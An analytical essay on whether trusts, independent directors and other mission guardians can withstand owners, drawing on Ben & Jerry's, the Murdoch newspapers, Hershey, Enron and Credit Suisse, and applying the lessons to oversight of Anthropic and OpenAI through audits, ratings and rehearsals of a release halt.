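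The independent directors, by contrast, say they used a power that the 2000 agreement gave them. They say Unilever broke the agreement by selling part of the brand without their approval, censoring them and depriving their charity of money. If they are right, Unilever defeated the mission and the guardians only failed to prevent it. Cohen said the fight was over whether Ben & Jerry's "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

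The directors' 2021 decision had a bad result, but calling it "the opposite of their mission" overstates it. Both accounts leave out that Zinger would have gone on selling the ice cream under licence if the directors had done nothing. They lost the chance to refuse a renewal later. In return they got promises of several million dollars for causes they supported and some distance from the Israeli business, since the English trademarks weren't part of the transfer.

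It is also unclear whether the mission was at stake. The agreement tied the board to the company's "historical social mission", which Fried and Reiter say concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and the company's articles described that mission as nonpartisan. If the directors went beyond it, Unilever's override was a check on their overreach. The case would still be a good example of an owner defeating a guardian, but a poor one of profit defeating a mission. Anyone who uses it to show that guardians overreach would need to explain why it also counts as a time when the mission lost.

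Ben & Jerry's activism now depends on the owner's willingness to allow it, even if the social mission has continued without the old directors. The 2000 agreement was meant to prevent that dependence. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a company spokesperson says Ben & Jerry's recently took stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights and criticised the Trump administration. Cohen says the company has avoided such criticism.

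Some investors don't see strong guardians as the problem. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a group of Magnum's shareholders asked how the company would preserve the independence of Ben & Jerry's board, because they feared the conflict was damaging the brand. Customers who pay more for ice cream because of the brand's social mission may stop if they think the mission is gone.

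Magnum has made Mittal's conduct part of its defence. In September it accused her of creating a toxic culture, appointing friends to the board and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to her employer, the Oakland Institute, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her counsel called the accusations intimidation over her advocacy for Palestinian human rights. She is suing for defamation, alleging that Unilever tried to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, as Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported. Neither side's accusations have been proven, but they suggest that a guardian who may face an owner in court should keep her charity's finances separate from her employer's.

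### Promises of independence at two newspapers

Rupert Murdoch twice bought famous newspapers by promising that guardians would protect their editors from him. The first time was in 1981, when his company acquired The Times of London and The Sunday Times, whose owner was threatening to close them. The British government allowed the sale without a full competition inquiry, but it imposed legally binding conditions. Murdoch needed the approval of a majority of the papers' independent national directors to appoint or dismiss an editor, and only the editors could give instructions to journalists.

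Murdoch made Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times for fourteen years, editor of The Times. About a year later, in March 1982, he asked Evans to resign. Evans resisted for several days and then left. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), Evans accused Murdoch of breaking the guarantees by interfering in the paper's politics and keeping him from controlling his own budget. Murdoch told the Leveson Inquiry into the British press in 2012 that the staff had been in revolt. Some senior journalists had wanted Evans to go, though others supported him.

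The national directors had a veto over dismissal, but Evans resigned, so they never had to vote. He could have refused to resign and forced a decision, but if he had won the vote, he would have gone back to work for an owner who controlled his budget and wanted him gone.

Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, got a similar protection when Murdoch's News Corporation bought it for about $5 billion in 2007. The Bancroft family, who controlled Dow Jones, worried about the paper's independence. News Corporation agreed that a five-member special committee would have to approve the appointment or removal of the managing editor, who ran the news pages, and the opinion pages' editor.

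Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the sale closed. The committee found out only after he had agreed to go. Its members complained publicly that the company should have told them earlier, but because he had resigned, they had no dismissal to reject. They then approved his successor, Robert Thomson, a former editor of The Times whom Murdoch had already made the Journal's publisher.

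Both guarantees failed because the guardians could veto a dismissal, but the owner obtained a resignation instead. An AI company would have the same gap if its trustees had to approve the dismissal of the head of safety but executives could pay her to resign. A better rule would require the trustees to interview any protected person before their departure takes effect. Requiring the trustees to approve any payment would also help.

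These two cases are weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because the same man was the buyer both times and the Journal's committee closely resembled the arrangement that had already failed in London. They show how an owner can get around a guardian. But neither conflict involved an obvious choice between the mission and a large sum of money, so they provide little evidence about how guardians behave when billions are at stake.

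The national directors at The Times eventually used their power when James Harding resigned as editor in December 2012. They declined to immediately confirm Murdoch's choice, John Witherow, amid concern that the company might merge its two papers. Witherow worked as acting editor for about nine months until they approved him in September 2013. In 2022 the government released the company from the 1981 conditions at the company's request.

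### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

A charitable trust controls The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and supports a school for children from poor families. The trustees choose their own successors and have enough votes to elect the company's directors. This gives them more formal power than almost any other guardian considered here.

In July 2002 the trustees announced that they were exploring a sale of the company to diversify the trust, which had more than half of its assets in the company's shares. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and protested. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction, and in September the trustees abandoned the sale. The share price had risen from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan, and it fell to $65 after the plan collapsed. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate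 Control* (2008), by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimates that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

Fried and Reiter set Hershey apart because its trustees' only duty is to keep the school funded. They can do that best when the company is profitable, so their mission gives them no reason to sacrifice profit. Share prices in 2002 support this reading because they show that investors wanted the sale, as the trustees did. The town and the state opposed it.

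Hershey is still informative about outside supervision. Within about two months, an attorney general stopped trustees who held a large majority of the votes. That is encouraging for anyone relying on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. But the attorney general in the Hershey case was defending local jobs in an election year, which is a far more popular cause than delaying software that millions of people want to use.

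The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and appoints a majority of its directors. Its objectives are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to support medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. Fried and Reiter argue that keeping control achieves the business objective and that the others depend on a steady flow of dividends, so here too the mission depends on commercial success. They add that the same reasoning could apply to most other Danish companies that foundations control, such as the brewer Carlsberg.

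The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power openly in October 2025. It wanted to replace more of Novo Nordisk's board than the directors did, and the company announced that its chair and six other directors would leave. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board the next month. No employees threatened to leave for a competitor. But the dispute was about how to run the business better, so it doesn't show whether the foundation would have won if it had asked the company to give up a profitable drug.

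Fried and Reiter are right to exclude both organisations from a class meant to predict what happens when mission and profit conflict. But the exclusion also removes most of the long, quiet successes from the evidence, because foundations have controlled some of these companies for generations without a public crisis. Perhaps the companies lasted because their founders chose missions that rarely conflict with profit. If so, their example is useful for designing a new company but gives little reassurance about Anthropic.

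### How the count depends on the class

The table applies the coding rule to nine conflicts, including OpenAI's in 2023.

| Guardian | Power | Conflict | Outcome | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2008 | Protect the social mission | Closing a plant in Vermont | Held, by the directors' account | Unilever, which dropped the plan |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2021–22 | Block harmful uses of the trademark | Sales in Israel and the territories | Failed | Unilever, which transferred the business |
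| Ben & Jerry's independent directors, 2025–26 | Choose and remove their own members | Term limits and a code of conduct | Failed so far | Magnum, with a court challenge pending |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Full control of the company | Dismissing Sam Altman | Failed | Employees and Microsoft |
| National directors of The Times, 1982 | Approve an editor's appointment or dismissal | Harold Evans's departure | Failed | Murdoch, and Evans by resigning |
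| National directors of The Times, 2013 | Approve an editor's appointment or dismissal | John Witherow's appointment | Delay | The national directors |
| Wall Street Journal committee, 2008 | Approve an editor's appointment or removal | Marcus Brauchli's departure | Failed | News Corporation, and Brauchli by resigning |
| Hershey trustees, 2002 | Large majority of the votes | Selling the company | Failed | The attorney general and a court |
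| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | Majority of the votes | Renewing the company's board | Held | The foundation |

The share that held depends on which rows an assessor includes.

| Reference class | Held | Share | Share if a delay counts as held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, one crisis each | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |
| The same companies, all four conflicts | 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Adding the newspapers | 1 of 7 | 14% | 29% |
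| Adding Hershey and Novo Nordisk | 2 of 9 | 22% | 33% |

With so few cases, the result can depend on how one of them is coded. The only success at Ben & Jerry's is the Waterbury plant, and the evidence for it comes from directors who were suing Unilever and wanted to show that the company had once respected their authority. If Unilever had other reasons to keep the plant open, the success rate in the second row falls from 25% to zero. Hershey could also be coded differently. The trustees lost, but someone who thinks their real mission was to look after the town would say that the mission was protected.

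For an AI company, the class that adds the newspapers is probably the most useful, because it is more varied than a class of two companies but still excludes guardians whose missions depend on profit. An assessor should give the OpenAI case extra weight, since it is the only one in which the fight put nearly the whole value of an AI company at risk. She should also record the range of shares before anyone converts one into a probability.

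The last column of the first table may be more useful than the percentages. None of the guardians that failed lost a vote under their own rules. Unilever transferred a trademark, Murdoch obtained resignations, Magnum rewrote bylaws, and OpenAI's employees threatened to take other jobs. The guardians had formal power over one decision, and their opponents achieved the same effect through a different one. Someone assessing Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore ask what executives or investors could do, without breaking any rule, to make the guardians' power irrelevant.

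### Conflicts that outsiders never hear about

Even a perfectly chosen class of comparable guardians contains only conflicts that somebody made public. Newspapers report a guardian's defeat when it leads to lawsuits, resignations or a fall in the share price, but they rarely report that an owner dropped a plan after a difficult meeting. Ben & Jerry's directors saved the Waterbury plant in a 2008 dispute with Unilever. Outsiders might still not know this if a later dispute had not led the directors to describe it in a court complaint in 2022.

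This bias makes guardians look weaker than they are, but a second one makes them look stronger, because when a guardian gives way without objecting, there is no defeat to report. In the two decades before 2021, for example, the directors at Ben & Jerry's may have silently accepted many decisions they thought were wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly the two biases can mislead. Suppose outsiders learn of 10% of the conflicts that guardians win, 80% of those they lose after an open fight, and none of those in which they quietly give in. Now compare two groups of companies, each with 100 conflicts.

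| | Guardians win | Guardians lose openly | Guardians surrender quietly | True success rate | Conflicts made public | Success rate in public cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong guardians | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 5 wins, 20 losses | 20% |
| Weak guardians | 10 | 5 | 85 | 10% | 1 win, 4 losses | 20% |

The public success rate is 20% in both groups, although the strong guardians win five times as often. That rate is too low for the strong group and too high for the weak one. Collecting more public cases would make the 20% estimate more precise but would not correct these errors.

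The number of public fights is weak evidence of how strong the guardians are. In this example, the strong guardians had 25 public fights and the weak ones had 5, because guardians who give in don't start fights. A long public silence is therefore slightly more likely with weak guardians than with strong ones. But this difference disappears if strong guardians deter managers from proposing anything controversial, and outsiders usually don't know how many conflicts there were to begin with.

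## Audits, ratings and rehearsals as substitutes for a real conflict

An assessor can test a safeguard without counting past conflicts or waiting for a new one. Auditors check controls that nobody has tried to defeat, commercial firms rate companies' governance for investors, and governments rehearse emergencies. She can borrow from all of these methods, provided she knows how well such checks have predicted what people later did.

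### How auditors test a safeguard

After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 and made many listed companies pay for an audit of their internal controls as well as their accounts. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. Under the PCAOB's standard for these audits, *AS 2201*, auditors test a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. A control has design effectiveness if it would work when competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if people with that competence and authority actually operate it that way.

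Suppose a company requires its finance director to countersign every payment above $1 million. This control is badly designed if an employee can avoid it by splitting a $3 million payment into four smaller ones, and badly operated if the director signs a stack of blank forms every Friday. Either fault lets a bad payment through, and an auditor who looks for only one can easily miss the other.

Auditors usually test a control's design by following a single transaction from its start to the company's books and questioning staff at each step. Testing whether the control operates as designed takes more work. The PCAOB ranks the methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and having the auditor perform the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. Tests provide more evidence when they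 cover a longer period or are done closer to the date of the auditor's opinion.

Auditors also need less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. They can report a serious weakness before it has caused any error, as long as a failure is reasonably possible. For example, if a finance director signs blank forms, auditors can report this as a serious weakness even if nobody has stolen anything.

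Many of the procedures around a mission guardian are used often enough to test in this way. An assessor with access to Anthropic could take the last ten board decisions that required advance notice to the trustees and check when each notice arrived. At OpenAI, she could follow one model from proposal to release and record when the safety committee first heard of it. Even an outsider can sometimes find an operating fault, such as the board seat that Anthropic's trust left empty for months in 2026.

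The power to refuse is much harder to test than countersigning, because the company has thousands of countersignatures on file for an auditor to repeat, but no refusal has yet taken place. At every company, auditors must consider the controls that stop senior managers from overriding other controls. These are the nearest thing in an ordinary audit to a power to refuse.

Auditors must withdraw or decline to give an opinion if a company restricts their work. An assessor should likewise decline to judge any power she can't examine, and leave that entry on her list open. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have now promised to admit may be able to fill in some of these entries.

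### The question that prosecutors add

American prosecutors also assess a company's compliance programme, the staff and procedures meant to keep employees within the law, when they decide whether to charge the company with a crime and how large a penalty to seek. The Justice Department first published its guidance for these assessments in 2017 and updated it in September 2024 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). In March 2026 it released a new enforcement policy that also encourages companies to invest in effective programmes, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

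The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2023) sets out three questions for prosecutors: whether the compliance programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and power to function, and whether it works in practice. The question about resources and power is a useful addition to the two that auditors ask, because a compliance officer may have a good rulebook and follow it faithfully, yet be so junior that sales managers ignore her.

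The more detailed questions also work well for mission guardians. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether compliance concerns ever led the company to stop or modify a deal. It also suggests asking whether managers refused requests for staff or money, whether compliance officers can meet directors without executives in the room, and how often those officers leave. An assessor could ask whether Anthropic's trustees have their own lawyer and technical adviser, who pays those advisers, and whether the company has ever turned down a request for more help.

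The department says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula, and it warns prosecutors that misconduct doesn't by itself prove a programme ineffective. But prosecutors begin after an offence, so they can trace what each safeguard did. An assessor of an untested company can see only how the safeguards are designed and how they work day to day, and she needs to know how well these predict conduct under pressure.

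### How well governance ratings predicted trouble

Rating firms once claimed they could make such predictions. After Enron and other large companies collapsed in 2001 and 2002, several firms sold scores meant to tell investors which companies had good governance. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) compared four of these ratings, as they stood at the end of 2005, with what happened to the companies over roughly the next two years. The outcomes included class-action lawsuits and restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

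| Rating | Method | US companies rated | Better scores went with fewer restatements | Better scores went with fewer lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 64 weighted variables | 5,059 | No | No |
| GovernanceMetrics International | Hundreds of factual questions | 1,565 | Yes | Only after adjusting for other factors |
| The Corporate Library | Analysts' judgement, graded A to F | 1,906 | Only for its accounting sub-score | Only before adjusting for other factors |
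| Audit Integrity | Mainly patterns in the accounts | 6,714 | Yes | Yes |

The four ratings hardly agreed with one another. The scores from ISS and GovernanceMetrics had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For the other five pairs, it was between about −0.01 and 0.08. Companies rarely change their takeover defences, but ISS's scores for those defences in 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for The Corporate Library's. ISS adjusted its formula from time to time, so many companies' scores probably changed when their governance had not.

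Even though the rating was statistically linked to later restatements, it gave investors little help. The researchers had the necessary financial data for 1,489 companies that GovernanceMetrics had rated, and 108 of these later restated their accounts. A model using only the financial data flagged 98 companies, 11 of them correctly. Adding the rating raised the number caught to 28 of the 108, but false alarms rose from 87 to 212. The model caught more of the troubled companies mainly because it flagged more companies overall, and the share of correct warnings barely changed, from 11% to 12%.

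These figures also give a real value for *q*, the chance that a company with a worthless safeguard would have looked just as good. Of the 108 companies that later restated their accounts, 80 received no warning even when the model included the rating. If we treat a restatement as the sign of a bad safeguard, *q* for a clean result was about 0.74. The true value is probably higher, because the researchers tested the model on the same companies they had fitted it to.

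In the published version, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) concluded that commercial ratings did not give shareholders useful information. ISS's owner dropped its single governance score in February 2010, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010). It also stopped giving extra credit to companies whose directors took ISS courses.

Academic scores have had problems too. The best known, the G-index of Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2003), counts how many of 24 provisions a company has that protect its managers from shareholders. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that in the 1990s, buying shares of the companies with the fewest provisions and betting against those with the most would have earned about 9% a year more than the risk warranted. Researchers writing in ProMarket (2021) checked the index against the companies' charters and found it wrong more than 82%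 of the time. Correcting it substantially weakened the 2003 result.

Work that isn't especially careless can still produce an error rate of 82%. If someone records each of 24 provisions correctly 93% of the time, and the errors are independent and don't cancel out, the total will be wrong for about 82% of companies. An assessor who relies on press summaries of a charter runs the same risk, as the conflicting reports about the fourth seat on Anthropic's board show.

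Design may still matter. The raters were scoring protection for shareholders, and would probably have marked a company down for giving its founders 50.1% of the votes or letting a trust without shares elect the board. Restating accounts is also quite different from putting profit before a mission. But the raters had thousands of companies to learn from and still did poorly, so someone scoring the governance of two AI companies should be wary of adding up points at all.

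### Central banks that were independent in law

Central banks resemble a mission guardian more closely. Many governments have told their central bank to keep prices stable and given it some legal protection from politicians who want lower interest rates before an election. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the law with practice. They scored the laws of 72 countries over four decades on matters such as who could dismiss the governor and how much the bank could lend to the government, and they counted how often each country replaced its governor.

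In industrial countries, central banks with greater legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, inflation was related to how often central bank governors were replaced, but not to their banks' legal independence. Argentina's law, for example, gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign when the government changed, or even when a new finance minister arrived. They lasted about thirteen months on average. Harold Evans left as editor of The Times in much the same way.

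Turnover isn't a perfect measure either, since a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep his job for decades. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan also collected data on governors in 137 countries for *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), and found that high inflation itself makes a governor more likely to be replaced. Some of the link between turnover and inflation may therefore exist because inflation leads to dismissals.

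*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, offers an explanation of when central bank reforms help. A new law has little left to fix where courts and parliaments already restrain politicians strongly, and politicians ignore it where almost nothing restrains them. In the paper's data, reforms reduced inflation mainly in countries between these extremes. If companies behave similarly, a trust would make the most difference where executives feel some outside pressure to respect it, but not so much that they would have behaved well anyway.

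An assessor can count the guardians who leave an AI company before their terms end and ask why they left, even though she can't judge the company by inflation as she might a central bank. Anthropic gained two new trustees in 2026. With so few trustees serving one-year terms, that isn't a warning sign in itself, but it would be if the two had replaced trustees who disagreed with management.

### Companies that announced a policy and didn't carry it out

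When a company announces that it will buy back some of its own shares, their price usually rises, but the announcement doesn't oblige the company to buy any. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied why some large US companies carried out the buybacks they had announced and others did not.

Companies were more likely to leave a plan unfulfilled if their chief executive had a lot of power over the board, if they had done so before, or if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had. Executives seem to learn, from their own experience or from others, that investors will reward an announcement without checking whether the company carries out the plan.

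The study shows who breaks such promises, but we shouldn't conclude that most companies do. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach, 1998) examined 450 buyback programmes from the 1980s. On average, companies bought 74% to 82% of the announced amount within three years, although about a tenth bought less than 5% of it. Since 2004, US companies have had to disclose their actual purchases in regular filings. *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior* (Alice Bonaimé, 2015) found that they completed more of what they announced after the change. Other conditions also changed, but this is encouraging evidence for making companies publish what they did as well as what they plan.

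Outsiders can check whether AI companies have followed through on many of the policies they announced. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. Anthropic gave its trust the promised board majority ahead of schedule, but a resignation ended that majority within about a month. A list of such promises, with the date of each and what the company had to give up to keep it, would be better evidence than a score for the policies themselves, though promises that required little sacrifice should carry little weight.

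### Enron's waived code

A well-designed safeguard can fail without any change to the rules, as happened at the Texas energy company Enron. Its code of conduct barred officers from profiting from businesses that dealt with Enron, unless the chairman found that an arrangement would not harm the company. In June 1999 the board ratified such a finding for Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, so that he could run an investment partnership that would trade with Enron. It did the same for a second, larger partnership that October. Fastow then stood to gain personally whenever Enron got the worse side of a deal with either partnership.

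The directors recognised the danger and added controls. The chief accounting officer and chief risk officer were to review every transaction with the partnerships, and board committees were to look over the deals once a year. Enron's directors included a former dean of Stanford's business school who had taught accounting, and in 2000 Chief Executive magazine ranked the board among the five best in the country.

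The controls didn't work. A special committee under William Powers, a law school dean, reported in February 2002 that officers had carried out the reviews poorly and that directors had not looked closely enough. On many of the approval forms, the signature line for Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president, was blank. Directors did not learn how much Fastow had made until October 2001, when he told them it was $45 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. Daines and colleagues noted that two of the rating firms later used Enron in their marketing, one saying its analysts had spotted the trouble in advance and the other saying its ratings could have helped investors avoid the losses.

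Enron's officers would have reassured an auditor who asked about the controls, but an auditor who checked the forms on file would have found missing signatures within about an hour. The controls were also poorly designed, because the officers who reviewed Fastow's deals were colleagues of the same rank.

The Enron case also suggests asking who may grant exceptions to any safeguard. Outsiders can find an amendment by comparing two versions of the text, but a waiver leaves the text unchanged, so anyone reading Enron's code in 2000 would have thought the ban still applied to Fastow. A company that wants outsiders to trust its safety policy could publish a list of exceptions and who approved each one.

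### The plan that Swiss authorities left unused

When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, a rescue plan was ready. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments had required the largest banks to prepare for their own failure, so that taxpayers would not have to save them again. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, would take control of the bank, cancel the existing shares and turn certain bonds into new ones. The former bondholders would then own a bank with enough capital to continue. FINMA had worked on the plan with foreign regulators for years.

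On Sunday 19 March the Swiss authorities announced instead that UBS, the country's largest bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to let the deal proceed without a shareholder vote at either bank, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that the prepared plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. No country had ever used such a plan on a bank of this importance, and she didn't think it was the time to experiment.

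Nobody tried the plan, so it would be too simple to say that it failed. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, reviewed the case in October 2023 and concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative, though it found problems to solve, such as how US securities law would apply to the new shares. The authorities may have been right that a sale to UBS was safer.

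The case still gives reason to doubt safeguards that people have never used. The officials had the power to carry out their plan, had prepared for it, and faced exactly the kind of emergency it was written for. They preferred a deal improvised over a few days, partly because the plan was untested. Guardians at an AI company would probably face a similar choice, because few executives would ask them simply to accept a dangerous release. Executives would instead offer a compromise, such as releasing the model to half the customers or adding a week of monitoring, which would look much less frightening than a halt that nobody had ever ordered.

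### What a useful rehearsal would contain

Rehearsing a halt could make it more familiar before anyone needs it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept a halt that has been tested in place of one that has been used. They don't prescribe the rehearsal, but the failures above suggest what it should include.

- **A specific, costly decision.** Trustees who are asked whether they would put safety first will say yes. They should have to decide whether to block a named model on Friday, after tests found that it sometimes hides what it has done, when a rival has just released a similar product and the finance chief puts the cost of a three-month delay at $15 billion.
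- **The real office-holders.** At Anthropic these are the current trustees and the directors they elected, and at OpenAI the members of the safety committee. A consultant who plays a trustee can test the procedure but not the trustee.
- **The information they would really have.** The company should send only what its contracts and habits would deliver in a real case. If the organisers hand everyone a complete briefing, they hide the fault they are most likely to find.
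- **A deadline.** The clock should start when management would first have told the guardians, and the release should go ahead if they don't finish in time.
- **An independent observer.** This person needs access to every meeting and should not depend on the company for future work.
- **A published result.** Outsiders need to know what the guardians decided, how long it took, what information they lacked and what the company has fixed since. The company can leave out technical details of the model.

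Halfway through the rehearsal, someone playing the chief executive should offer a tempting compromise. Others could play a large investor, a supplier of computing power and a group of employees who threaten to resign. If OpenAI's directors had held a one-day rehearsal like this, they might well have realized in 2023 that Microsoft could offer to hire the staff.

A rehearsal needs an independent observer because its organisers may interfere with a result they dislike. In 2002 the US military spent about $250 million on a war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the opposing side, sank sixteen American ships in the simulation's opening days. The organisers restored the ships and restricted his later moves, and he gave up his command in protest.

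Publishing a rehearsal's findings also lets outsiders press for the problems to be fixed. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic that involved more than 900 people, including ministers. The report concluded that the country's preparations could not cope with such an outbreak. The government didn't publish it until October 2020, months into a real pandemic, and had not acted on many of its lessons. If the findings had been public in 2017, opposition politicians and doctors could have asked every year what had been done about them.

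Companies may also learn to behave well just for an exercise that is held regularly. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. An observer could likewise choose the week and scenario of an exercise without telling management.

### What a rehearsal can and cannot reveal

Rehearsals are better at exposing unclear rules and authority than a lack of courage. The trustees may ask for a test report and learn that the company considers it confidential. Two people may each believe they have the authority to call an emergency meeting, or neither may believe they do. At Anthropic, an exercise that required the trust to replace a director would quickly show whether anyone else must consent to filling the fourth seat. At OpenAI, an exercise could show whether the Foundation's board believes it may replace the safety committee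 during a halt, and when the two attorneys general would hear about it.

Delay is the easiest fault to measure. Suppose trustees learn of a release four days ahead, but need two days to get the documents, one to meet and ten to replace a director who won't vote for a halt. Even if they are determined to stop the release, they will finish nine days late. The company could fix this by giving two weeks' notice, or by agreeing that no release goes ahead until the trustees have answered. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Publishing how long the mission's guardians need to stop a release would also be useful.

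No exercise can show how the same people would act with their fortunes at stake. Economists have studied a mild version of this problem by comparing what people say they would pay for something, often a good cause, with what they pay when the money is real. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) reviewed 29 such studies and found that people overstated the amount by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a median factor of only 1.35 across 28 studies, with a few very large exaggerations. Most of these experiments involved small sums, and we have no data on how much people exaggerate when the hypothetical sum is as large as the $10 billion a founder might give up in an exercise.

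A refusal in a rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that guardians would hold firm in a real conflict, but a failure to refuse is strong evidence that they would not. Audits are similar, because it is easier to show that a safeguard fails than that it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of committed guardians would block the dangerous model in an exercise, and so would 80% of guardians who would give way in reality. The committed guardians are then only about 1.2 times as likely as the others to refuse, but the others are four times as likely to let the model through (20% against 5%).

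Guardians also have a reason not to rehearse everything in front of management. If the trustees reveal whom they would appoint as interim chief executive, or which supplier they would call first, executives who may one day oppose them can prepare a response. Trustees could rehearse the most sensitive steps privately with their own lawyer and disclose only that they did so and how long it took. Outsiders would learn less, but the trustees would be better prepared.

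The closest substitute for a conflict is probably a small, real decision. For example, guardians could delay an ordinary release by two weeks for tests that they believe the model needs and management believes it doesn't. Some customers would complain and some revenue would arrive late, so the guardians would have to withstand real displeasure. They should do this only for a good reason, since a delay staged for practice would waste the company's money and damage their own credibility. If no such occasion comes up in several years of frequent releases, an assessor can reasonably ask the guardians which releases they examined and why they didn't object.

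## Assessing a company whose records are closed

Guardians can decline to answer such questions, and companies rarely publish the records that would answer them. An outsider has to rely on what laws, lawsuits or unhappy employees have made public. These sources differ in what they leave out and in how much someone would lose by lying in them.

### Seven sources, from most to least reliable

| Source | Who produces it | Penalty for falsehood | What it leaves out |
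|---|---|---|---|
| Charters filed with the state | The company's lawyers, with an officer's signature | Perjury for false statements of fact | Private agreements, and how people use their powers |
| Regulators' agreements | The company and public officials | A lawsuit, or loss of the officials' approval | Terms the officials wanted and didn't get |
| Securities filings | The company, its lawyers and its bankers | Lawsuits by investors, and prison for deliberate lies | Arguments inside the board |
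| Court exhibits and testimony | Both sides of a lawsuit | Perjury for false testimony, and sanctions for faked exhibits | Anything neither side wanted to use |
| Former staff | People who have left the company | Lawsuits for defamation or breach of contract | Meetings they didn't attend, and events after they left |
| Press leaks | Insiders, through reporters | Usually none for an anonymous insider, but libel suits for the outlet | The insider's motive, and often the rest of the document |
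| Company statements | Executives and press officers | Weak, outside securities and consumer law | Unfavourable facts |

A charter comes first because it creates the powers that most other sources only describe. Even a mistaken voting threshold in a charter is the rule until somebody corrects it. Agreements with regulators also create obligations, so they rank above a prospectus. This order is only a starting point, because an email that an executive wrote before anyone expected a lawsuit may be better evidence of her motives than her later sworn testimony.

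The most reliable sources contain the least information about how people behave. Anthropic's prospectus lists Dario Amodei as holding 245,259,100 Class A shares, according to Financial Express, but the company doesn't have to disclose how often the trustees have disagreed with him.

Even a charter can mislead someone who reads it alone, because it may refer to private agreements. In earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, loops found a rule that certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders. Three of five directors make 60%, and four of seven make 57%, so the trust's majority would have fallen just short on a board of either size. Anthropic has since dropped the rule from the charter, but loops suspects that the unpublished investors' rights agreement still gives the preferred stockholders'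 director some powers.

Old versions of a charter show what a company has changed. In 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), and later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Willison points out that nonprofits must file public documents with the tax authorities every year, so OpenAI's history is easier to follow. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during its restructuring, but Jesse Fried told Gioino that he doesn't consider this very important, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. A change of wording is a good reason to check whether anyone's powers also changed.

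A prospectus is fairly trustworthy because investors can sue over a serious misstatement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies respond by warning about almost everything, so a warning that the mission may reduce profits is weak evidence that the mission will reduce them. A prospectus can also be published late. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, but the public didn't see a prospectus until 26 October, 24 days before the shares began trading.

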